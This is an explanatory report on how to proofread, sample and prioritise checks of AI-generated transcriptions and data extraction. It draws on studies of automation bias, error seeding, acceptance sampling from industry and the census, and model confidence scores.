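Motivation matters too. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The four that did not find it all tested experts on work like their own. Someone checking their own ancestors' names may therefore proofread better than a worker paid by the page. However, Dratsch's radiologists were also experts at a familiar task, and most of them still followed the wrong suggestions.

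Outside the laboratory, clinicians who drafted medical documents with AI reported checking 70% of the text on average, according to *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*. Those who trusted the software more checked less, and those who had seen it make errors checked more. Checking only part of the text may be sensible if they concentrate on the risky passages, but the survey doesn't show whether they did. If people keep checking because they see errors, they may proofread a more accurate model's output less carefully.

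### Visual checking, reading aloud and retyping

Experiments on data entry come closer to proofreading a transcription. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Check It*, gave 38 students 20 paper data sheets and a spreadsheet that was supposed to contain the same 680 entries. The researchers had planted errors in the spreadsheet. Each student used one of three methods to find and correct them:

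| Method | Students | Average errors left in 680 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Type everything again and let the computer show mismatches | 19 | 0.47 |
| Check the screen while a partner reads the paper aloud | 7 | 1.14 |
| Compare the screen with the paper by eye | 12 | 12.42 |

In a study by Johnson and colleagues, visual checking left about 26 times as many errors as retyping. The abstract gives the ratio as 14, which doesn't match the paper's results, and *Unreliable numbers* cites a factor of 30 from data-entry experiments. The exact ratio is unreliable because retyping left fewer than one error per student, so a few more errors would have changed it a great deal. Johnson and colleagues don't say how many errors they planted, so we can't calculate a catch rate.

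In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with 412 students and added a fourth method, reading the data aloud alone. Retyping again removed the most errors but was slower. Reading aloud with a partner had looked nearly perfect when seven students tried it, but this time it was often substantially less accurate than reading aloud alone. Reading aloud alone was also better than visual checking for one type of data. The researchers recommend reading aloud alone or visual checking when there is no time to retype everything.

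They also suggest that retyping would work better if a new person resolved the mismatches, because someone who sees that two entries differ may concentrate on making them match instead of going back to the paper original. The same advice applies when someone retypes an AI transcription and compares the two versions.

The students were untrained and were checking ordinary data sheets. Retyping should lose some of its advantage with faded handwriting, because a second reader may make the same mistake as the first.

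### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Nobody can tell from a proofread page how many errors the proofreader missed. Planting known errors in the transcription, also called seeding, gives an estimate. Suppose a project plants 20 errors, and its checkers find 14 of them along with 35 real ones. The catch rate for planted errors is 14/20, or 70%. If the checkers found real errors at the same rate, then

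total real errors = 35 / 0.70 = 50

so 15 remain. This would have helped in the study of the German Text Archive, where the measured accuracy depended on how many errors the proofreaders overlooked.

Planting 20 errors gives only a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Finding 14 of the 20 is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which would leave between 5 and 42 real errors. Finding 140 out of 200 would narrow that to between 11 and 20 real errors. The project also has to keep a list of the errors it planted so that it can remove the ones the checkers miss.

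The calculation underestimates how many errors remain if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose checkers find 18 of 20 planted errors (90%), such as "3#5 dollars", but only 25 of 50 real ones, such as a plausible but wrong "315 dollars". The estimated total is then 25/0.90, or about 28 real errors, which would leave three unfound instead of the true 25.

The errors therefore need to be realistic, and a second AI model can supply them. When Humphries compared three models, most of the flagged words were right in the first model's version and wrong in another's. Putting some of those wrong readings into the transcription would give the checkers plausible mistakes based on the real image. These mistakes would still differ from the errors all the models share, which may be harder for people to spot as well.

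A project can also estimate the total number of errors without planting any, by having two people proofread the same pages separately. If one finds 30 errors and the other finds 25, with 15 in common, the second person has found half of the first person's errors. That suggests the second person catches 50% of all errors, which puts the total at 25/0.5 = 50. Together they have found 40, so about ten remain. Here too the estimate is too low if some errors are obvious and others are hard, because both people will find the obvious ones.

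### Planted errors also change how people look

Planting errors makes errors more common, which can improve checking. Airport security uses a similar method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, tells screeners when they have spotted one, and records their performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether this method helps people find real targets in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

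In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 extra displays. For about half the students, the extra displays were scattered through the task, and every one contained a planted T. For the rest, the extra displays came in one block halfway through, and only half contained a planted T. After each planted T, a red circle showed where it was. False alarms stayed at around 2% or less, so the students had not simply started reporting a T more often.

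However, when students in the second experiment looked for either a T or an O, planting only Ts helped them find Ts but not Os. In the third, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were the other, and the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but didn't inspect more of the display. A fourth experiment suggested that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone.

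One precaution is to plant every kind of error that matters, because checkers who keep finding changed digits may look hard at digits and overlook a missing line. Checkers may also catch a smaller share of errors on pages without planted ones, so a project that plants errors only in its first hundred pages can't assume that they will do as well on the next thousand.

Telling people to be more thorough may not help. Becker and colleagues list remedies that failed to remove the effect, including forcing a delay before people answered, telling them live which parts of the display they had not looked at, and showing the display one half at a time.

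### Adding more checkers

More checkers should find more errors, unless the project decides by majority vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who looked for blast cells, a sign of leukaemia, in images of white blood cells. In a laboratory experiment where a tenth of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts, and a majority vote of seven students missed slightly more.

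If three proofreaders each independently have a chance p of catching an error, the chance that at least two of them catch it is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is less than p whenever p is below one half, so a majority vote then catches fewer errors than a single proofreader. With a catch rate of 30%, a majority of three would catch only 22% of errors, while the chance that at least one of them notices a given error is 1 − 0.7³ = 66%. A transcription project should therefore check the image again whenever any one proofreader has a doubt. This produces more false alarms, but each requires only a second look. The gain will be smaller if all three tend to miss the same errors.

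Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, which the app revealed after each response. Blasts appeared in a fifth of these feedback images for some users and in half for others. The users who saw more blasts in the feedback images missed fewer in the unlabelled ones, but they also raised more false alarms. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed blasts for both groups, so the difference came from what the users had learned to expect.

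Some users answered yes or no, while others gave a probability on a slider. When blasts were rare in the feedback, the combined answers of nine people missed 28% of blasts with yes-or-no answers and noticeably fewer with probabilities. The researchers then used the feedback images to correct each person's probabilities, and the group's average after that, with the formula

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

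where p is the stated probability, f(p) is the corrected one, and α and β are the values that best fit the known answers. In one set of labels, about three quarters of the images to which the group gave a probability of 29–43% really were blasts. If α were 1 and β were 1.67, the formula would raise a stated 36% to 75%, and the image would count as a blast. With both corrections, the group missed about 9% of blasts, and its false alarm rate was about 3%. Correcting only the individuals made matters worse, because the group still underestimated how likely blasts were.

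Blasts were far more common in this experiment than errors are in a good AI transcription, and the users saw no earlier answer that might sway them. The method could still help with proofreading. Checkers could rate how doubtful each reading looks, and planted errors would show how doubtful a reading should look before a second person checks it.

### People checking AI-extracted data

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested human checking of AI output in six ongoing systematic reviews, described in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. A systematic review gathers the results of many studies, so someone has to copy facts such as patient numbers and outcomes from each paper. The researchers compared data extracted by a version of Claude and verified by a person with data produced entirely by people. Adjudicators who didn't know which method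 had produced an answer judged 9,341 items from 63 studies.

| | AI extraction, human verification | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Required items found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Recorded items that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The researchers used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all far behind current models, so today's models might do better. The results support having a person check AI extraction instead of having people do all the extraction. But they cover only the finished data, so they don't show how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught.

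Most of the errors were omissions. The values that either method recorded were almost always right, but each method missed more than a tenth of the items it should have found. A checker who compares each extracted value with the paper won't notice a missing one. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the paper or from a list of what the paper should contain.

The judgements were partly subjective. The two methods gave different answers for 22.8% of items, but their error rates, 9.0% and 11.0%, add up to only 20%, so both answers must have been acceptable in some of these cases.

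Smaller experiments had similar results. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers were 85% accurate with AI suggestions and 80% accurate without them, and they worked 27% faster with the suggestions, but two people are too few to show how others would do. In a randomised trial by Guido and colleagues, research staff who used AI to help check patients' records for possible cancer trials were as accurate as manual review and took much less time. The manual work used for comparison in these studies is also imperfect. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students, concluded that having two people extract the data was not enough to keep errors low.

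*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) tested whether an AI model could do the checking by planting errors in data that people had extracted from ten sources. The model found two of the 61 wrong entries. It accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates and all seven wrong descriptions of a study's aim. It also missed three of four irrelevant passages and 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong column or source. It cited page numbers for some of the false entries it accepted.

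Newer models may be better checkers, but this one failed much as people do in dependent verification, by accepting the existing answers. A project can instead have a model extract the data again without seeing those answers, then compare the two versions.

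## How many items must be checked before a batch can be accepted?

An archive can decide whether to publish its transcription of the ledger by checking a random sample of the 10,000 amounts against the page images. If the sample contains few enough errors, staff can publish the whole batch without proofreading the rest. This is called acceptance sampling. It limits the risk of publishing a bad transcription, but doesn't correct errors in the unchecked amounts.

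### Sample size, allowed errors and two risks

A sampling plan consists of the sample size n and the number of errors c that the sample may contain before the archive rejects the batch. If a share p of the items is wrong, the binomial formula gives the chance that the batch passes:

P(accept) = sum, for i from 0 to c, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Each term is the chance of finding exactly i errors, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. Suppose the archive checks 300 amounts and allows three errors:

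| True error rate | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 3% | 2% |

Statisticians call the curve through these points the operating characteristic curve. If the archive considers an error rate of 0.5% good and 2% unacceptable, the plan has a 7% risk of rejecting a good batch and a 15% risk of accepting a bad one. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% and 10% as the usual targets for these two risks.

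Allowing only two errors would cut the risk of accepting the bad batch to 6% but raise the risk of rejecting the good one to 19%. Reducing both risks requires a larger sample.

### From telephone parts to census forms

The method comes from the telephone industry. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories had to decide whether to accept deliveries of parts without testing every one. Their 1929 paper, *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, showed how to limit the risk of accepting a bad delivery with as little inspection as possible. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) gave inspectors ready-made plans, so they didn't have to do the calculations. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), the need to check war materials then gave the method a large boost.

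The US Census Bureau began using sampling to check clerical work around 1940, a practice Deming and Geoffrey describe in *On sample inspection in the processing of census returns*. The Bureau's *Effectiveness of Quality Assurance* describes a later example. In the 1990 census, keyers typed about 15 million handwritten answers to the question about race, in 111,307 batches. When a batch was checked, a second keyer retyped the answers on some or all of its forms. If more than 2.5% of the answers in this sample were wrong, the original keyer had to repair the whole batch.

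The average error rate was 5.21% in rejected batches and 0.25% in accepted ones. Part of this gap is automatic, since a batch could fail only if its sample had an error rate above 2.5%. The gap still matters, because if every batch had the same error rate, chance alone would decide which ones acceptance sampling rejected.

The Bureau later criticised its own use of a 2.5% limit for samples of every size. Suppose 5% of the answers in a batch are wrong. The limit allows one error in a sample of 40 answers, and the batch passes 40% of the time. In a sample of 400, it allows ten errors, and the batch passes only about 1% of the time. An archive should therefore calculate the number of allowed errors for each sample size instead of applying one percentage to all.

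### Accepting only a perfect sample

The simplest plan allows no errors. The formula then shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that all n items are correct. To give a batch with error rate p at most a 5% chance of passing, the archive needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, this gives 299. If staff check 299 amounts and find no errors, the archive can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the amounts are wrong. The 95% means that if more than 1% were wrong, a sample of this size would be error-free less than 5% of the time.

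The binomial formula treats the batch as endless. A slightly different formula, the hypergeometric, takes its size into account:

| Error rate to rule out | Checks, endless batch | Checks, 1,000,000 items | Checks, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 299 | 294 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,990 | 2,588 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 29,512 | 9,500 |

Batch size hardly affects how many items must be checked until the sample becomes a large part of the batch. A large archive can therefore get the same assurance as a small one by checking a much smaller share of its items. In the ledger of 10,000 amounts, an error rate of 0.01% means one wrong amount. Staff would have to check 9,500 amounts for a 95% chance of finding it, so they might as well check them all.

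The archive also needs a full sample for each group it wants to assess separately. To rule out a 1% error rate for surnames, ages and amounts separately, it needs 299 checks of each. In the 2000 census, the contractors' checks concentrated on overall accuracy, but the Census Bureau also wanted to find errors in particular questions. *Quality Assurance Challenges in the United States’ Census 2000* (Whitford and Reichert, 2001) reports that the Bureau therefore selected 768,000 forms, about 0.5% of the total, for a separate check.

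### The rule of three

If you check n items and find no errors, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate, at 95% confidence. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up.

Humphries found no invented passages in his test set of 10,060 words, and he concludes on Generative History that models no longer invent text, at least not more often than once in 10,000 words. By the rule of three, the test rules out only rates above 3/10,060, or roughly 3 per 10,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 per 10,000, a set of this size would contain no inventions 37% of the time. Supporting his figure would take about 30,000 words without an invention.

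Generative History reports ten runs of the same documents. The output was almost identical each time, so the repeat runs add very little evidence about other documents.

Counting words probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a model that loses its place on a page may invent a whole paragraph. If we count documents instead, finding no inventions in 50 rules out only a rate above about 6%. Inventions may well be very rare now on such material, as Humphries says, but a project with 5,000 letters can't conclude from this test that it will have none.

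### Allowing a few errors

A plan that allows no errors often rejects good batches. Suppose the archive wants to rule out an error rate of 0.1%, and the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit. The batch passes the 2,995-check plan only 22% of the time. Plans that allow some errors can give the same protection with a larger sample:

| Errors allowed | Checks | Chance of passing at 0.1% errors | At 0.05% | At 0.01% |
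|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 5% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 16,962 | 5% | 77% | over 99.9% |

The best number of errors to allow depends on the transcription's error rate. If the rate is around 0.01%, allowing one or two errors prevents most false rejections with a moderate amount of extra checking. If it is 0.05%, the batch still has nearly a one in four chance of rejection even with 16,962 checks.

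A larger sample can also reduce the total work, because a rejected batch usually needs much more checking. In an example from Dodge and Romig, parts come in batches of 1,000, and inspectors check every part in a rejected batch. Usually 0.45% of the parts are defective, but a batch with 3% defective parts must have only a 10% chance of passing.

| Defects allowed | Sample size | Usual batches rejected | Average parts inspected per batch |
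|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 1 | 125 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 2 | 170 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.6% | 255 |
| 6 | 325 | almost none | 325 |

The plan with the smallest sample requires the most inspection because it sends more than a quarter of typical batches to a full check.

Another way to save work is double sampling, in which a borderline result leads to a further sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a batch of 1,000 items. In the single-sample plan, inspectors check 134 items and accept the batch if they find at most three errors. In the double plan, they check 88 items, accept the batch if they find at most one error, and reject it if they find four or more. If they find two or three, they check another 88 and accept the batch if the two samples contain at most four errors in total. Under either plan, a batch with 5% errors passes about 8% of the time.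 If the true error rate is 1%, the double plan requires about 106 checks on average, a fifth fewer than the single plan.

Dodge and Romig warn that the interruption and extra handling can cancel out the savings. This is less of a problem with transcriptions, because software can display another random sample immediately.

The archive has to set the rules for any further sampling before it starts checking. Suppose it plans to check 299 items and accept the batch only if all are correct, but finds one error. A plan that allows one error from the start requires 473 checks, so staff may be tempted to check another 174 items and accept the batch if those are all correct. This gives a batch with 1% errors a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of accepting it from 5% to 7.6%. Drawing a new sample of 299 after every failure raises the risk further, to about 40% over ten attempts.

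### Checking rejected batches in full

In rectifying inspection, staff check every remaining item in a rejected batch and correct the errors. They also correct any errors they find in the samples of accepted batches. If the checking is perfect and each batch contains N items, the average error rate afterwards is

outgoing error rate = P(accept) × p × (N − n) / N

Dodge and Romig used the highest value this rate can reach as a guarantee, because the long-run average stays below it however bad the incoming work is. For batches of 10,000 amounts, with 299 checks and no errors allowed, the formula gives:

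| Error rate before inspection | Batches that pass | Average checks per batch | Average error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 1,646 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,807 | 0.07% |
| 0.33% | 37% | about 6,400 | 0.12% |
| 1% | 5% | about 9,500 | 0.05% |

The published data contain the most errors when the model's error rate is moderate. A model with 1% errors produces cleaner published data than one with 0.33%, because at 1% nearly every batch fails and staff check almost everything. The 0.12% limit therefore depends on a lot of manual checking. It is also an average over many batches, so a single batch that passes could still have an error rate well above 0.12%.

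Lyberg points out that designing an efficient plan requires a fair idea of the error rate beforehand. If the work is worse than the desired standard, so many batches fail that checking every item from the start may take less work. An archive can estimate the error rate from a small pilot sample before it chooses a plan.

Rejected batches also need another check after repair. The 1990 census plan called for rechecking every repaired batch, but staff rechecked only about half. Almost 8% of those still had enough errors to need a second repair. The U.S. Census Bureau estimates that, as a result, at least 79 of the 111,307 batches reached the final data with significant numbers of errors, even though they had already failed the first check.

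### Sampling a steady stream of work

A project that transcribes new documents every day may not have natural batches. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposes a solution for clinical trials, where the benefit of typing everything twice was in dispute. Staff type the data once and then check part of it under a continuous sampling plan, a method from manufacturing. The basic version works like this:

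1. Check every item until a set number in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a random fraction of the items.
3. After finding an error, correct it and return to checking every item.

The amount of checking therefore rises when the work gets worse. If i is the required run of correct items and f is the fraction checked afterwards, then

share of items checked = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]

With a run of 300 and a fraction of 10%, staff check 13% of items when the error rate is 0.1%, and 69% when it is 1%. If they catch every error in the items they check, the long-run outgoing error rate stays below about 0.37%.

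Single entry in clinical research has a pooled error rate of 0.29%. At that rate, staff using continuous sampling would check 21% of the fields and reduce the error rate to 0.23%. This is much less work than typing everything again, but the error rate stays above the 0.14% reported for double entry. To reach 0.14%, staff would have to check about half the fields. Continuous sampling is therefore a good replacement for double entry if 0.23% is acceptable, and it lets a trial's managers decide in advance how to balance checking work against accuracy.

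The Census Bureau used a similar rule in 2000 for clerks who matched census records with records from a follow-up survey. Reviewers checked every decision a clerk made until they had checked 200 and the error rate was below 4%. They then checked only a sample, but returned to full checking if the rate rose above 4%. Whitford and Reichert add that managers could change the limit if the work was moving too slowly. A looser limit saves time but lets more errors through. Cevis and Peregoy, in *An Overview of Quality Control Procedures in the Economic Area*, warn against reducing checks during a backlog, because errors are especially likely when staff are under pressure.

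Full checking at the start makes particular sense for people, who improve with practice. In the 1990 census, keyers averaged 2.15% errors in their first batch and 0.33% in their last. An AI model doesn't improve by transcribing more pages, but its error rate can jump when the handwriting changes. If the rate jumps to 5% while staff are checking one item in ten, they will find the first error after about 200 items on average. Around ten of those items will be wrong, and nine of them will have passed unchecked. A project can limit the damage by going back and checking the items since the last correct one in the sample.

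### When checkers miss errors

All these figures assume that checkers find every error in the sample. If they find only half, as Statistics Sweden often assumed for people who could see the existing answer, a batch with 1% errors looks like a batch with 0.5%. In general, a zero-error plan needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − cp)

where c now stands for the catch rate. At 50%, the sample roughly doubles, from 299 to 598 checks. A plan that allows errors needs a similar increase, with the number of allowed errors unchanged.

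Sampling can give false assurance if the plan doesn't account for errors that checkers miss. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* describes a plan from the US health statistics centre that requires 90 checks and allows up to seven errors. If the checkers catch every error, a batch with 14% errors passes about 5% of the time. If they miss half the errors, it passes 71% of the time.

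Missed errors also undermine rectifying inspection. With a catch rate of 50%, even a full check of a rejected batch leaves half its errors. If the original error rate is 1%, the average after inspection is about 0.6%, five times the supposed limit. If it is 4%, about 2% of published items are still wrong. The error rate after inspection therefore keeps rising with the original rate instead of staying below a low limit.

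The 1990 census suggests that catch rates can be low even when checkers retype the answers. In batches that passed, the checkers measured an error rate of 0.51%. An independent study in which two people typed each answer and a third settled their differences found 1.14%. Part of the gap came from hard cases that the rules didn't always cover, such as crossed-out answers that were still legible. The checkers could read the original keyers' notes on how they had handled these cases, so the checks weren't fully independent. The people in the study also had less time pressure. If the catch rate equaled the ratio of the two error rates, it would be 45%, and the 299 checks would have to increase to about 670.

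A project can estimate its own catch rate by planting errors, but it should use the low end of the range of rates compatible with the result. In the earlier example, finding 14 of 20 planted errors was compatible with a catch rate as low as 46%. At that rate, 650 checks would be required.

Checkers can also mark correct readings as errors. If they do so once in 1,000 items, a perfect batch fails the 299-check plan 26% of the time. A second person should therefore look at each reported error before the archive rejects a batch.

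### When errors cluster on pages

It is convenient to open a few pages and check everything on them, but items on the same page tend to be right or wrong together. After finding that the first ten amounts on a page are correct, a checker learns less from the next ten than from ten amounts on other pages. If staff check m items per page and r is the correlation between errors on the same page, the sample should be larger by a factor of about

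1 + (m − 1)r

If r is 0, errors fall independently and the factor is 1. If r is 1, every page is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and the factor is m. For 20 amounts per page, the 299-check plan becomes:

| Correlation within pages | Factor | Amounts to check | Pages to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 299 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 868 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 3,140 | 157 |
| 1 | 20 | 5,980 | 299 |

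The formula is only approximate for samples with so few errors, and a project has to estimate r from a pilot. Missed errors further increase the number of checks needed. With a correlation of 0.1 and a catch rate of 50%, it rises from 299 to more than 1,700.

Checking only one item per page avoids the larger sample that clustered errors would otherwise require. In the earlier example of a parish register, all the errors fell on one page in twenty, and more than a fifth of the names on those pages were wrong. For a 95% chance of opening at least one bad page, staff need to open 59 pages. Reading all 320 names on each means reading nearly 19,000 names. Checking one name on each of about 280 pages gives them the same chance of finding an error. They open more pages but read far fewer names, which is usually less work if the software can jump straight to the right line.

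### What belongs in one batch

Dodge and Romig advise against combining goods made from different materials or by different methods. A batch of AI transcriptions should therefore contain one type of document, all transcribed by the same model version with the same instructions and settings. A new model version starts a new batch even if the documents are the same, because the earlier sample measured the old version's errors.

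Mixing document types can hide a group with many errors. Suppose a collection has 9,000 typed entries with no errors and 1,000 handwritten entries, 5% of which are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.5%, so the collection passes the 299-check plan 22% of the time. Only about 30 of the 299 checks fall on handwritten entries. If staff check 299 handwritten entries separately, the chance of finding no error is less than one in a million.

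A long record of good work can justify a smaller sample, but only while conditions stay the same. Harris reports that, in the early 1980s, the health statistics centre went from checking 900 codes and allowing 45 errors to checking 90 and allowing seven. Both plans almost always accept work with the usual error rate of about 3%. But a batch with 6% errors has an 11% chance of passing under the larger plan and an 83% chance under the smaller one. The centre accepted that it would notice a decline more slowly because the smaller plan saved a lot of staff time. A new AI model has no such record, so its first batches need the larger sample.

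### Drawing the sample

Staff should draw the sample after the transcription is final. If someone changes the instructions, runs a correction model or switches software afterwards, the sample no longer represents the text being accepted. Drawing it late also keeps anyone from taking extra care with the items that staff will check.

Every item must have a chance of selection. The health statistics centre once tried checking codes in the order clerks had produced them, stopping as soon as the result was clear. Harris calculated that this could cut checking by almost 88%. But errors weren't spread evenly through the batches, and codes near the end had no chance of selection, so the centre switched to drawing each stage of the sample from the whole batch.

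In the surveys Cevis and Peregoy describe, staff took items at regular intervals from a random starting point. This usually works, but it can fail if the interval matches the layout. On pages of 40 records, taking every 40th record always selects the same line, so the sample may never include the cramped entries at the bottom. Software can just as easily pick items at random.

The sample should also start from the page images, because an entry that the model skipped can't be selected from the transcription. Software can choose a random page and position, and staff can then find the entry there and look for it in the transcription. A missing entry counts as an error.

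## Which items should be checked first?

Random sampling is good for measuring the error rate but slow at finding errors. If 1% of the amounts in a ledger are wrong, a person who picks amounts at random checks an average of 100 images for each error found. A signal that separates wrong readings from right ones, even crudely, lets the person start where errors are more likely. Such signals include disagreement between models, the model's confidence, rules the data should satisfy, and knowledge of which material is hard to read.

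### Two numbers for any warning signal

A useful signal flags a large share of the errors, and a large share of its flags are errors. Statisticians call these shares recall and precision. Suppose a signal flags 400 of a ledger's 10,000 amounts:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,560 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The method flags 400 images, which include 60 of the 100 errors. Someone who checks only those images finds an error in 15% of them, compared with 1% of all images. Correcting these errors cuts the overall error rate from 1% to 0.4%.

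Either number is easy to maximise alone. Flagging everything catches every error, and flagging only obvious mistakes like "3#5 dollars" raises no false alarms. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the share of material sent to people alongside the rate of critical errors in what the system accepts automatically. Measuring that error rate takes extra work because reviewers see only the flagged items, in the table's top row.

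### What a confidence score is

A conventional recogniser gives each word a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means certainty. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability. *HistoRAG* (2026), a system for questioning scanned local history books, turns these into two scores for each line:

average confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

lowest confidence = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

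If a line has 29 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one doubtful digit with 0.60, its average confidence is 0.98, which barely reflects the doubt about the digit. Its lowest confidence, 0.60, makes that doubt clear. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) looks for local peaks in uncertainty for the same reason.

If a company doesn't give users access to token probabilities, a user can still ask the model to rate its answer or mark doubtful words. *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026) describes a transcription of 51,008 scans from the Russian rocket pioneer's archive, in which the model marked 299,939 readings as uncertain, about six per scan. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take more than 800 hours.

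Scores are calibrated if readings with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. To test this, researchers sort checked readings into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share of its readings that are right. If a band's average score is 99% but only 180 of its 200 readings (90%) are right, the gap is 9 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of readings in each band.

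A well-calibrated score can still be useless for choosing what to check. If a model gives every reading a score of 90% and gets 90% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores can't separate right from wrong. So researchers also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

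### Conventional recognisers at the Berlin State Library

*How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?* (Bubula, Baierer and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence scores with true word error rates on historical pages. For Tesseract, the correlation was between −0.84 and −0.95 on three sets of pages, so pages with low average confidence usually had many errors. For Eynollah, another recogniser, the correlation was −0.81 on Belgian newspapers but only −0.50 on a second set.

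Across nearly five million pages, Tesseract's average word confidence rose from 0.67 for fifteenth-century books to 0.88 for twentieth-century books. A library could use such scores to decide which books to transcribe again with a better model.

But the same score can mean very different error rates. Average confidence over the whole collection was 0.785. The lines that Bubula and colleagues fitted to two of their test sets, each read with a different Tesseract model, give:

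WER = 0.892 − 1.034 × 0.785 = 8%

WER = 1.565 − 1.652 × 0.785 = 27%

A library therefore has to check some of its own pages before it can turn a score into an error rate. Even a page average that predicts the number of errors well can't show which words are wrong.

### Language models' confidence

Tests of language models have had mixed results. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about text in images and videos and used several signals to decide whether to accept each answer. For one small Qwen model, these decisions were right 67% of the time when based on token probabilities, 65% when based on agreement among repeated answers, and 60% when based on the model's own rating from 1 to 5.

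Three newer studies are closer to transcription. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, had GPT-4o extract fields from invoices. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on invoices and advertising orders. Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, trained a small model to read the index pages of land registers in Bangladesh. The table gives the AUROC for each signal:

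| Signal | Kumar | Jin and colleagues | Munim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | – | 0.927 |
| Lowest token probability | – | – | 0.946 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.692 | 0.550–0.736 | – |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 | 0.544–0.728 | – |
| Trained combination of many signals | 0.928 | 0.908–0.997 | – |

GPT-4o's token probabilities were badly calibrated as well as poor at ranking. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 24.5 points, about what a model would get if it assigned 98% to every field and was right on 73%. Kumar argues that many errors come from blurred print or confusing layouts, which the model's probabilities don't reflect. A classifier that used only a conventional recogniser's reading of the same page scored 0.896. The test had 267 fields, so small differences between methods mean little.

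Some of the wrong values in the bank study came with very high stated confidence. Gemini mistook a document's sender for its recipient with 95% confidence, and the time of printing for the date of issue with 94%. Jin and colleagues' combined system could approve 49–72% of fields without review, but with a target error rate of 10%, which is far too high for most archives.

The Bengali model's probabilities may work better because it was making a different kind of error. A model that is unsure which of two similar digits it is reading splits the probability between them, but a model that correctly reads the wrong date on an invoice can give every digit a probability near 1. Training on about 41,000 similar pages may also have helped.

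Munim and colleagues send a page to full review if any field contains a token with a probability below 0.99. This rule flagged 47% of the index pages, including 97.2% of those with errors. Of the 2,702 pages that passed, 19 contained an error. Only about 27% of the flagged pages contained one, so the method is mainly useful for identifying a large set of nearly clean pages that need only a quick look.

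The threshold doesn't transfer perfectly between villages. A threshold of 0.965 gave 99% accuracy among passed pages in one group of villages but 98.7% in another. Even at 0.99, accuracy among passed pages was below 99% in 5 of 15 villages, though three of these had fewer than 60 passed pages. The team recommends a stricter threshold for each new village and an audit of the pages that pass.

### Rules, sums and links to other records

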